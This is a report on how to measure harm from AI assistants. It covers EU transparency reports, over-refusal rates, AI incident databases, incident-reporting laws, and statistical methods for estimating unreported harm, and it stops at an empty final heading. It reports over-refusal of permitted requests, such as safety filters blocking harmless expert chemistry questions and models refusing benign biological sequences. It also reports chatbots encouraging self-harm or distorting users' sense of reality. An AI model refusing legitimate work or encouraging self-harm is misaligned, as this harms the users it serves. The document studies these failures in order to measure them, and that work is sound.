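The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, requires companies to publish more than Anthropic's three totals. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* lists the number of government orders, the amount of content removed, and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Companies that host content must also count notices, which are reports from users and approved organizations about content they believe is illegal. Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports for 2025, with standardized spreadsheets for the counts and separate documents that explain what the counts cover.

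Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the law applies to. Anthropic says the required format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report concerns content moderation, so it might not include users who received dangerous advice or a needless refusal from Claude.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more products, including ChatGPT, its search feature, the customized versions of ChatGPT that users build, and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the relevant provision in 2025. Its counting rules make other figures easy to misread:

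- OpenAI records warnings as suspensions. If it issued 1,000 warnings and 100 real suspensions and received 10 complaints about the suspensions, the complaint rate would look like 0.9% when it was really 10%.
- A single piece of content can lead to several actions, so the number of actions can exceed the number of items.
- OpenAI sorts notices by the category that the reporter chose, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none. A thousand notices about self-harm are therefore a thousand allegations.

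Companies have not always reported an error rate, even though the law requires one. In the accuracy and error section of its 2024 report, OpenAI described a new moderation model that improved by 42% on an internal test. The test used the area under the precision-recall curve, a single number that summarizes the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. A rise from 0.50 to 0.71 would be a 42% improvement, as would a rise from 0.60 to 0.85. The percentage does not show how often the system wrongly removed something.

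Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law does not define accuracy, so a company could base the figure on complaint outcomes. By that method, Anthropic's error rate for the first half of 2026 would be 0.37%, and it would fall if the company made appeals harder to file. The law also does not require companies to set a target in advance.

Even basic numbers in DSA reports can be doubtful. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new standard format from eight large social media platforms. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, although the country's residents, businesses and monthly foreign tourists total only about 28.5 million. Per-user rates calculated from YouTube's figure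 would be far too low.

The number of notices also depends on whether people think reporting is worthwhile. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's form for European users to report harmful ChatGPT responses. It published the result under the title *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The lack of a reply does not prove that OpenAI ignored the reports, but users who hear nothing may not report again.

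More data may follow because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings stricter duties that OpenAI must meet by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page lists 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature. In late 2025 Anthropic said it was well below the threshold, so its reports may remain less detailed than OpenAI's.

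### Measuring wrongful refusals

Over-refusal means refusing or restricting a request that the rules, properly applied, allow. The number of over-refusals, like the number of violations, depends on how the rules are worded. If a new rule forbids all questions about medication doses, refusing a nurse's ordinary question about a dose no longer counts as over-refusal. A developer comparing two rule sets should therefore have reviewers judge refusals under both against one fixed standard of what an assistant ought to answer.

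The most direct way to measure wrongful refusals is to audit a random sample of refusals from live traffic. Reviewers need the conversations and the assistant's instructions. They also need a sample of the sensitive requests that the assistant answered, to estimate the total number of allowed requests.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 are sensitive. The rules allow 12,000 of these and forbid 8,000. The assistant refuses 3,000 of the allowed requests and 7,000 of the forbidden ones, and nothing else. The developer could report three different rates.

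| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |
| Share of allowed sensitive requests that the assistant refused | 3,000 ÷ 12,000 | 25% |
| Share of all requests that the assistant wrongly refused | 3,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The 25% is the best measure of how the assistant treats legitimate users when the rule matters. The 30%, which is the share of refusals that were wrong, can fall even if that treatment stays the same. If users sent twice as many forbidden requests and the assistant behaved as before, it would refuse 14,000 of them instead of 7,000, and the 30% would drop to 18%.

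A developer auditing refusals has to find them first, and searching for phrases such as "I cannot" misses replies that decline in other words. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a keyword detector on responses from a model whose internal activity the researchers had altered. The detector found 46 of 80 refusals and raised one false alarm. A change in an assistant's tone could therefore look like a change in how often it refuses. For example, a detector that finds 95% of blunt refusals and 20% of gentle ones would count 800 refusals if an assistant gave 800 blunt and 200 gentle ones. If the mix shifted to 400 blunt and 600 gentle, the detector would count 500, although the total would still be 1,000.

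What users do after a refusal can also help identify wrongful ones. A person who rephrases a request and then gets an answer may have been wrongly refused the first time. But if a nurse mentions her profession only on the second attempt, the first refusal may have been reasonable. People who want forbidden help also rephrase their requests, and when they succeed, the assistant's mistake was answering. Abandoned conversations are even harder to interpret, since users leave both when they have given up and when they have what they need. These signals are better for choosing which conversations to audit than for calculating a rate. Like user complaints about refusals, they also miss people who never realize that the assistant held something back.

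### Published refusal rates

An average refusal rate can hide frequent wrongful refusals among a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop users from tricking its models into giving dangerous help. The researchers found that the filters did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic. However, the filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. If expert chemistry questions made up 0.1% of traffic, wrongly blocking 26% of them would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.026 percentage points. Larger versions of the filters generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection.

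Two 2026 studies used test prompts instead of live traffic, and both show why a refusal rate needs a breakdown. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 100 biological sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 benign ones.

| Model | Refused overall | Benign sequences refused | Toxin stand-ins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.5% | 18 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
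| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 37 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had similar overall rates, but Sonnet 5 refused twice as many benign sequences. Even the refusals of toxin stand-ins may have been mistakes, because the task was to screen for danger.

*RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven of the 19 models tested refused these prompts only 9% to 73% of the time. If such a model rarely refuses legitimate biology questions, that may be because it rarely refuses anything. A developer who claims to have reduced over-refusal should therefore also report how often the assistant now answers requests it should refuse. The refusals by Anthropic's models came from a content filter, not from the models' own replies, so rewriting a behavior rule might not have changed them.

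## Using public incident databases and legally required reports

Developers keep most of the flags, complaints and appeals they receive inside the company. Outsiders rely on public incident databases, which draw mainly on the news, and a few laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident record can prove that an assistant fails in a certain way and show how the failure happened, but not how often it happens, because the databases don't record how much assistants are used and the laws cover only the most serious events.

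### How an event becomes an entry

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit a source, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not verify every claim, so an entry records an allegation. They usually don't count a chatbot's wrong answer as an incident if nobody relies on it.

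The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident led to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly have led to such harm. The models also label the individual articles, and the group gets the most common label, so the monitor can record an incident as a hazard because of how journalists described it.

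A third collection, the AIAAIC repository, covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and people choose its entries too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes those entries as news summaries on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and the misuse of deepfakes.

The databases' definitions can lead to different counts of the same event. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot encourages a teenager to take an overdose, and a parent reads the messages in time to prevent it. Newspapers report the story in March, and the family sues in June. The AIID would record one incident, because it counts near harm, and would add the lawsuit to the same entry. The OECD monitor would probably record no incident, because nobody was injured, but two hazards. It adds articles to an event for only four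 days, so news of the lawsuit would probably create a second entry.

If the chatbot's own safeguard, rather than the parent, had ended the danger, the AIID would usually record nothing, because its editors don't count it as near harm when a built-in safeguard works as designed. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which a behavior rule worked.

### Totals and yearly counts

Mengesha and colleagues report that by about mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AIID had held just over 750 in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). These are running totals, and AIID editors also add older events, so the near-doubling does not mean that 700 incidents happened in those two years. The OECD's description gives two daily averages for new incidents and hazards, about 10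 and about 30, which would mean about 3,650 or 11,000 a year.

Yearly counts are available for a single topic, self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user to self-harm or failed to discourage them.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
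| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

Such incidents tripled, rose sixfold or rose almost tenfold, depending on the row. The other six AIID entries for 2025 were three safety tests and three general stories, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Most of the OECD entries were duplicates or general stories. When a language model estimated how many conversations each AIID entry represented, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general stories. Analysts who want to count harmed people therefore have to read the entries.

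### Evidence of a failure, but not its rate

A well-documented incident can show a developer what its tests missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, describes a 14-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. In a relationship like this, harm can build up without any single reply breaking a rule, so a test that grades one reply at a time could miss it. Similar incidents suggest that a failure recurs and should have its own test. Establishing whether a particular rule was at fault requires a separate causal analysis.

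The number of incidents is much less informative. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for one assistant and 4 for another. If the first has a hundred times as many users, it has only a tenth as many recorded incidents per user. Even that comparison is valid only if outsiders notice and report the same share of harms for both assistants.

Incident databases built from news reports probably do not represent the full range of harms. News coverage favors sudden and dramatic harm, well-known products and English-speaking victims who can tell their story, so large English-speaking companies are overrepresented. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely make the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) also depends on a small group of contributors. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people, most of whom submit what they happen to read.

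The study of children drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers independently coded each incident after a pilot round and settled disagreements by discussion. They assigned 316 incidents to sexualization, such as fake nude images of classmates, and 79 to addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn that the ranking of harms by incident count reflects what reaches the public, not how often each harm happens to children.

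They also coded the main failure behind each incident.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organizations and people deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Behavior of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The 15% is not the share of incidents that better behavior rules could have prevented. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers treat this mainly as a deployment failure, but an assistant's rules could also require it to avoid such topics with children. The sample also includes incidents unrelated to an assistant's rules, such as those involving deepfakes and a school's weapon detector. The coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers call these findings provisional.

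### What companies tell investors

Companies themselves add little to the public record. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They compared these incidents with the risk warnings in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. A language model sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

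For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%).

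The share of incidents without a matching warning to investors fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A company can lower its share by listing more kinds of risk, so the fall is not evidence that AI became safer. In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The study counts this incident as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. Such a warning does not show whether Gemini's rules were adequate or how often Gemini broke them.

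The comparison also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### Estimating harm per use from public sources

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to add the missing denominator. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using direct counts where they exist and combining partial sources where they don't. If neither is possible, experts can suggest a range. Finally, the analyst uses the trends in harm and exposure to place the harm in one of four categories.

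| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot separate the trends, the harm is "unclassifiable". For chatbots and self-harm in the United States, the researchers made these estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with users at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
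| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of risky conversations | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations increased about 1.7-fold while risky conversations tripled, so the researchers classify the trend as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty, they assign a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

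The drop from 60% to 33% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had no count of risky conversations, so they applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% of weekly users to all chatbots throughout both years. An error in that estimate would not affect the failure rate, because it would change the number of risky conversations and the number of bad responses by the same proportion. The failure rate comes from OpenAI's tests of successive models on deliberately difficult conversations, not from live traffic. The result therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond better. The incident databases supplied only a minimum for the amount of harm, which was too low to have much effect.

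The method would be more useful to a developer, which could replace these assumptions with labeled samples of its own conversations.

### Incidents compared with usage, 2023 to 2025

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with usage across the industry. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in whether AI can be insured. Its incident index averages four series, each measured relative to 2023 where data exist.

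| Series | What it includes | Main biases the paper describes |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Media attention raises the count, but growing underreporting probably outweighs this |
| OpenAI disclosures | Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation actions and child-safety reports | Better detection raises the count, which includes duplicates and prevented harms |
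| Anthropic disclosures | Account bans and child-safety reports | Better detection raises the count, and data are missing for the early period |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 | The count follows the legal market, is mostly American and covers alleged harms |

The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that AI models process, and business spending on those models, which counts twice.

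From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The paper suggests that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use, but calls the evidence "directional but not definitive".

To turn the fall in recorded incidents into a fall in harm, one has to assume something about reporting:

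growth in recorded incidents = growth in use × change in harm per use × change in reporting rate

Harm per use fell by about 80% if the reporting rate stayed the same, and by about 60% if the rate halved. It hardly changed if the rate dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, and roughly doubled if the rate dropped to a tenth. A large drop in the reporting rate is plausible for the AIID, because neither newspaper space nor its contributors' time is likely to have grown 19-fold. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting dominates that series. Estimating the reporting rate would require other data.

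Trout and colleagues test the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio falls in 44 of 45 versions. No single series therefore drives the result, but the test cannot reveal a bias that the remaining series share. Every version in which the ratio falls includes the AIID, the lawsuits or both, and both sources depend on outsiders noticing a harm and pursuing it. The ratio rises sharply in the one version that keeps only the company disclosures. The researchers reasonably attribute much of that rise to missing data for 2023, but this gap means that the company figures cannot confirm the fall.

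Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. The paper calls the incident index a simple average of four series. Removing one positive number from an average of four can raise the average by at most a third, here from 3.77 to 5.03, but the paper reports 5.94 when it removes the AIID. Its treatment of the missing years may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't describe that treatment in enough detail to check.

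The only comparison that uses incidents and usage from the same company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by an average of about 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. Better detection at OpenAI may hide some real improvement, according to the paper, but the size of that effect is unknown.

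The index also includes events other than harm from an assistant's responses. Its lawsuits include copyright disputes, and its account bans do not measure an assistant's mistakes. Anthropic banned more than five times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so an updated index could reverse the trend and rise steeply even if Claude's responses were no worse.

The paper's data support the claim that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use. Given the biases the paper lists, they do not establish that harm per use fell, because a falling reporting rate could produce the same result. A developer also could not use the index to determine which behavior rules had helped, since it combines many products and kinds of harm.

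### Serious incidents that companies must report

Mandatory reporting could avoid the dependence on news coverage, but the existing laws are narrow. The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover only a few developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
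|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring | National authorities | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
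| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state | Within 72 hours |

Under the EU law, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The two state laws mainly cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

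As of December 2026, the EU duty for systemic-risk models and California's law are in force, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the reporting duty for those systems will probably have little practical effect before then. Even then, it would not cover most conversations with a general-purpose assistant, which is not normally a high-risk system.

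None of the 2026 studies described above uses aggregate figures from these reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU law does not require the authorities to combine the reports or make them public. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Even complete summaries would count only incidents, and an analyst would still need to know how much people used each model to calculate a rate.

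### Harm below the legal thresholds

A very large share of the harm to assistant users probably falls below these thresholds, though nobody has published a figure. Anthropic's study of Claude found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, a rate that would mean about 48,000 cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The consequences, such as an ended relationship, can be painful and lasting but would rarely count as a serious incident under EU law.

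Even among the much graver cases that the Human Line Project collected, only 21% of the accounts mention a hospital admission. The broken relationships and lost jobs in other accounts would not normally trigger a report. A death linked to a chatbot's responses could qualify under the EU's definition if the provider learned of it and recognized the link. Under California's law, a death would normally qualify only if it involved a catastrophic risk, stolen model weights or a loss of control.

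## Estimating how much harm goes unreported

Dividing the number of valid complaints by the reporting rate gives the number of harms, but the reporting rate cannot be calculated from complaints alone. The best way to estimate it is to use a random sample of harms that reviewers find without relying on complaints. Without such a sample, an analyst can compare two incomplete lists of cases or calculate the range of harm counts consistent with the reports.

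### Tracing a random sample of harms

A developer can estimate the reporting rate by drawing a random sample of conversations or users, finding the harms in it, and calculating what share of them someone had already reported.

US government inspectors have measured how much patient harm hospitals fail to capture. An investigation had identified 299 harms among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these harms. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered for 266 of them. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the remaining 16% were unclear. Severe harms were no more likely to be captured than temporary ones. In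 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

The share of harm captured depends on which systems are counted. An earlier report, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share at only 14%, but it covered incident reporting systems alone, while the later report also covered other surveillance. A developer should likewise calculate one capture rate for complaints alone and another for all the ways it learns of harm.

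The reporting rate for an assistant is hard to estimate mainly because harms are rare. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of Claude conversations, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 48 cases. If users had complained about one of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 11%. Each complaint could then represent between 9 and about 1,900 harms.

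Dividing the number of complaints by the estimated number of harms gives a more precise reporting rate than tracing individual cases. Suppose the 100,000 conversations, in which reviewers found 48 cases of harm, came from a total of ten million. The ten million would then contain about 4,800 harms. If the developer received 96 valid complaints about those conversations, the reporting rate is 96 ÷ 4,800, or 2%, with an interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.7%. The complaints must concern the kind of harm that reviewers can recognize in a transcript, or the two counts are not comparable. Reviewers' false alarms also make the reporting rate look too low. If half of the 48 cases were not real harms, the true rate would be 4%. Tracing individual cases is still useful because it shows which kinds of harm people fail to report.

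### What transcripts miss and surveys distort

A transcript rarely shows whether the user later lost a job, stopped taking medication or recovered. Even a user's statement that something happened may be part of a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. For some of them, journalists had investigated the real-life events described in the logs, and interviews with many of the participants also supported the accounts. A developer's reviewers normally have no such outside evidence.

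They may also be unable to tell what caused a user's decline. Hospitals had the same difficulty with patients' records. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that hospitals found 20% of the missed harms hard to distinguish from the underlying disease.

Surveying users some weeks later can fill part of this gap. Surveys are better than transcripts for recording outcomes, though transcripts are better for recording what the assistant did. When Morrin and colleagues coded the Human Line Project's reports, paired raters agreed 99.5% of the time on self-harm but only 73.5% of the time on whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

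Ideally, a developer would have both survey answers and conversation logs for the same person. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked answers to an optional pop-up survey with users' internal account identifiers, so researchers could compare what people said about themselves with classifier labels on their conversations. They did this partly because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than how they behave. Researchers without access to a company's logs have to ask users for their chat histories. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 1,131 Character.AI users completed a paid survey, but only 237 also provided their chat histories, for an extra $20. People with the most distressing or embarrassing conversations may have been the least willing to share them.

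A survey can also bias the estimated reporting rate if people who complained are more or less likely to answer it than other harmed users. Suppose 40 respondents say an assistant harmed them, and company records show that four of them had complained, which gives a rate of 10%. If 40% of the people who had complained answered the survey, but only 20% of the other harmed users did, the four respondents represent 10 people who complained and the other 36 represent 180 who did not. The true rate is then 10 ÷ 190, or about 5%. Surveys also miss users who have died or closed their accounts, and some respondents will blame the assistant for harm it did not cause.

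### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture comes from wildlife biology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch are marked. Applied to an AI assistant, the method uses two lists of harms in place of the two catches.

Suppose complaints reveal 200 harms, audits reveal 300, and 30 appear on both lists. Complaints therefore captured 30 of the 300 harms that the audits found, or 10%. If they also captured 10% of all harms, the total is:

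200 × 300 / 30 = 2,000

The developer has seen 200 + 300 − 30 = 470 of these, so about 1,530 remain unseen. Accounting only for chance, the 95% interval for the estimated total is roughly 1,400 to 2,500.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of harm, in the same period and among the same users.
- Every case on the lists is a real harm. If 100 of the 300 audit cases were false alarms, the estimate should have been 200 × 200 / 30, or about 1,333.
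- The developer matches cases correctly. If it had recognized only 20 of the 30 matches, it would have estimated 3,000 harms.
- A harm that appears on one list is no more or less likely than any other to appear on the other list.

The last assumption usually fails, because a conspicuous harm is more likely both to upset a user and to catch an auditor's attention. Suppose the harms are of two kinds:

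| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of harms | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Found through complaints | 80 (40%) | 120 (2.5%) | 200 |
| Found through audits | 60 (30%) | 240 (5%) | 300 |
| On both lists | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 2,000, but the true number is 5,000. The conspicuous cases make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

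Calculating each kind separately gives the right answer here, 80 × 60 / 24 = 200 and 120 × 240 / 6 = 4,800. But the second figure depends on only six matches, and differences within each kind could still make the estimate miss cases. The estimate also excludes harms that neither method can find, such as those that leave no trace in the conversation and that the user never recognizes.

The opposite error occurs if the support team removes conversations from the audit pool once a user complains. Fewer harms then appear in both the complaints and the audit, so the estimate is too high. Auditing a random sample of all conversations largely avoids both errors, because complaints don't affect which conversations auditors read. This makes the method the same as tracing a random sample of harms.

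### Bounds on the harm rate

A developer with no second source can still calculate the range of possible harm rates. Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, do this by replacing missing data with the most and least favorable values instead of assuming that the missing cases resemble the known ones. For example, in the hospital study, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harms, and the status of about 42 others was unclear. The capture rate was therefore between 35%, if they had captured none of the unclear cases, and 51%, if they had captured all of them.

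Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a way to use AI incident databases to bound the effect of automation on harm. They note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. They do not apply the method to any incident data.

For a single harm rate, the calculation is:

harm rate = recorded rate / (1 − unreported share)

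If a developer records 0.4 harms per 100,000 conversations, the possible range depends on the largest unreported share it considers plausible.

| Largest plausible unreported share | Harms per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.4 to 4 |
| 98% | 0.4 to 20 |
| 99% | 0.4 to 40 |

Raising the assumed share of harm that goes unreported from 98% to 99% doubles the upper limit on estimated total harm. A vague belief that "nearly all" harm goes unreported is therefore of little use for estimating how much harm there is.

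Two rule sets can still be ranked if their estimated ranges of harm do not overlap. Suppose between 2% and 6% of harms are reported under each, and complaints fall from 0.6 to 0.15 per 100,000 conversations. Harm was then between 10 and 30 per 100,000 conversations under the old rules and is between 2.5 and 7.5 under the new ones, so there is less harm under the new rules. If complaints fall only to 0.3, the new range is 5 to 15, which overlaps with the old one, and the ranking is uncertain.

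A limit on how much the reporting rate changed is often more useful than a limit on its level:

new harm / old harm = (new complaints / old complaints) × (old reporting rate / new reporting rate)

If the developer can show that the reporting rate changed by at most a factor of 1.5, a drop in complaints from 0.6 to 0.3 means harm fell by at least 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). This holds whether people report 2% of harms or 20%.

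### What an E-value covers

Even with complete reporting, a difference in harm may come from a difference between users. For this problem Srivastava and Sah suggest the E-value, again without applying it to data. It measures how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain a difference entirely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose harm is twice as common under the old rules as under the new ones. The E-value is then 2 + √2, or about 3.4. If the real cause is that more users were vulnerable under the old rules, vulnerability would have to be about 3.4 times as common among those users, and vulnerable users would have to be about 3.4 times as likely as other users to suffer harm. If one of these links is weaker, the other has to be stronger. Whether a cause that strong is plausible is a matter of judgment.

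An E-value is easy to misuse with complaint data because it does not measure how much unequal reporting would explain a difference in complaints. If people report harms twice as often under the old rules, complaints will be twice as common even when harm is identical. The twofold difference in reporting then explains the whole difference in complaints, although the E-value is 3.4. A developer should therefore set separate bounds on how much reporting rates could differ.

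### Evidence from drug safety

Drug regulators have long relied on spontaneous reports, which doctors, pharmacists and patients send in when they suspect that a medicine caused a side effect. Researchers can estimate how many side effects go unreported by comparing these reports with more intensive monitoring. A systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), covered 37 studies from 12 countries that made such estimates. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

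At the median rate of underreporting, each report represents about 17 side effects. It represents fewer than 6 if 82% of side effects go unreported and 50 if 98% do, so even typical studies differ by a factor of nine. Serious side effects were not consistently more likely to be reported. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, the median unreported share was 95% for all side effects and 80% for more serious ones, but in hospital studies it was still 95% for the more serious ones.

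Reporting rates can differ widely, even for life-threatening drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring program. At one Australian hospital, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions.

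Applying one product's reporting rate to another is risky, even when the products are similar. *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* examined reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, in people taking cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. It estimated the number of cases for each drug by multiplying the rate of hospital cases in a population study by the drug's national use, then compared that number with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An estimated 5.0% of cases were reported for atorvastatin, 14.2% for simvastatin and 31.2% for cerivastatin. At those rates, one drug could have about six times as many reports as another that caused the condition equally often.

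Publicity probably explains part of this. After a letter warned health care providers about cerivastatin, its estimated reporting rate rose from 14.8% to 35.0%. An analyst who looked only at reports per patient could have concluded that the drug had become more than twice as dangerous.

A later study, *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017), found an even wider spread. It estimated that between 0.01% and 44% of statin side effects were reported to the FDA, depending on the drug and the side effect. For some biological drugs, the figure exceeded 100% because the FDA received more reports than the expected number of cases. This is a sign that the estimate of cases is too low or that some reports are duplicates or name the wrong drug.

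*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a review that had linked underreporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 studies of attempts to increase reporting. In five of them, a training session with a reminder card and a report form tripled the number of reports. In another, adding questions about side effects to a hospital discharge form doubled the number. The reviewers rate this evidence as low in certainty, and no study measured whether false reports also increased. Still, effects of this size suggest that a developer could double its complaints by redesigning its complaint form.

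### Comparing types of report

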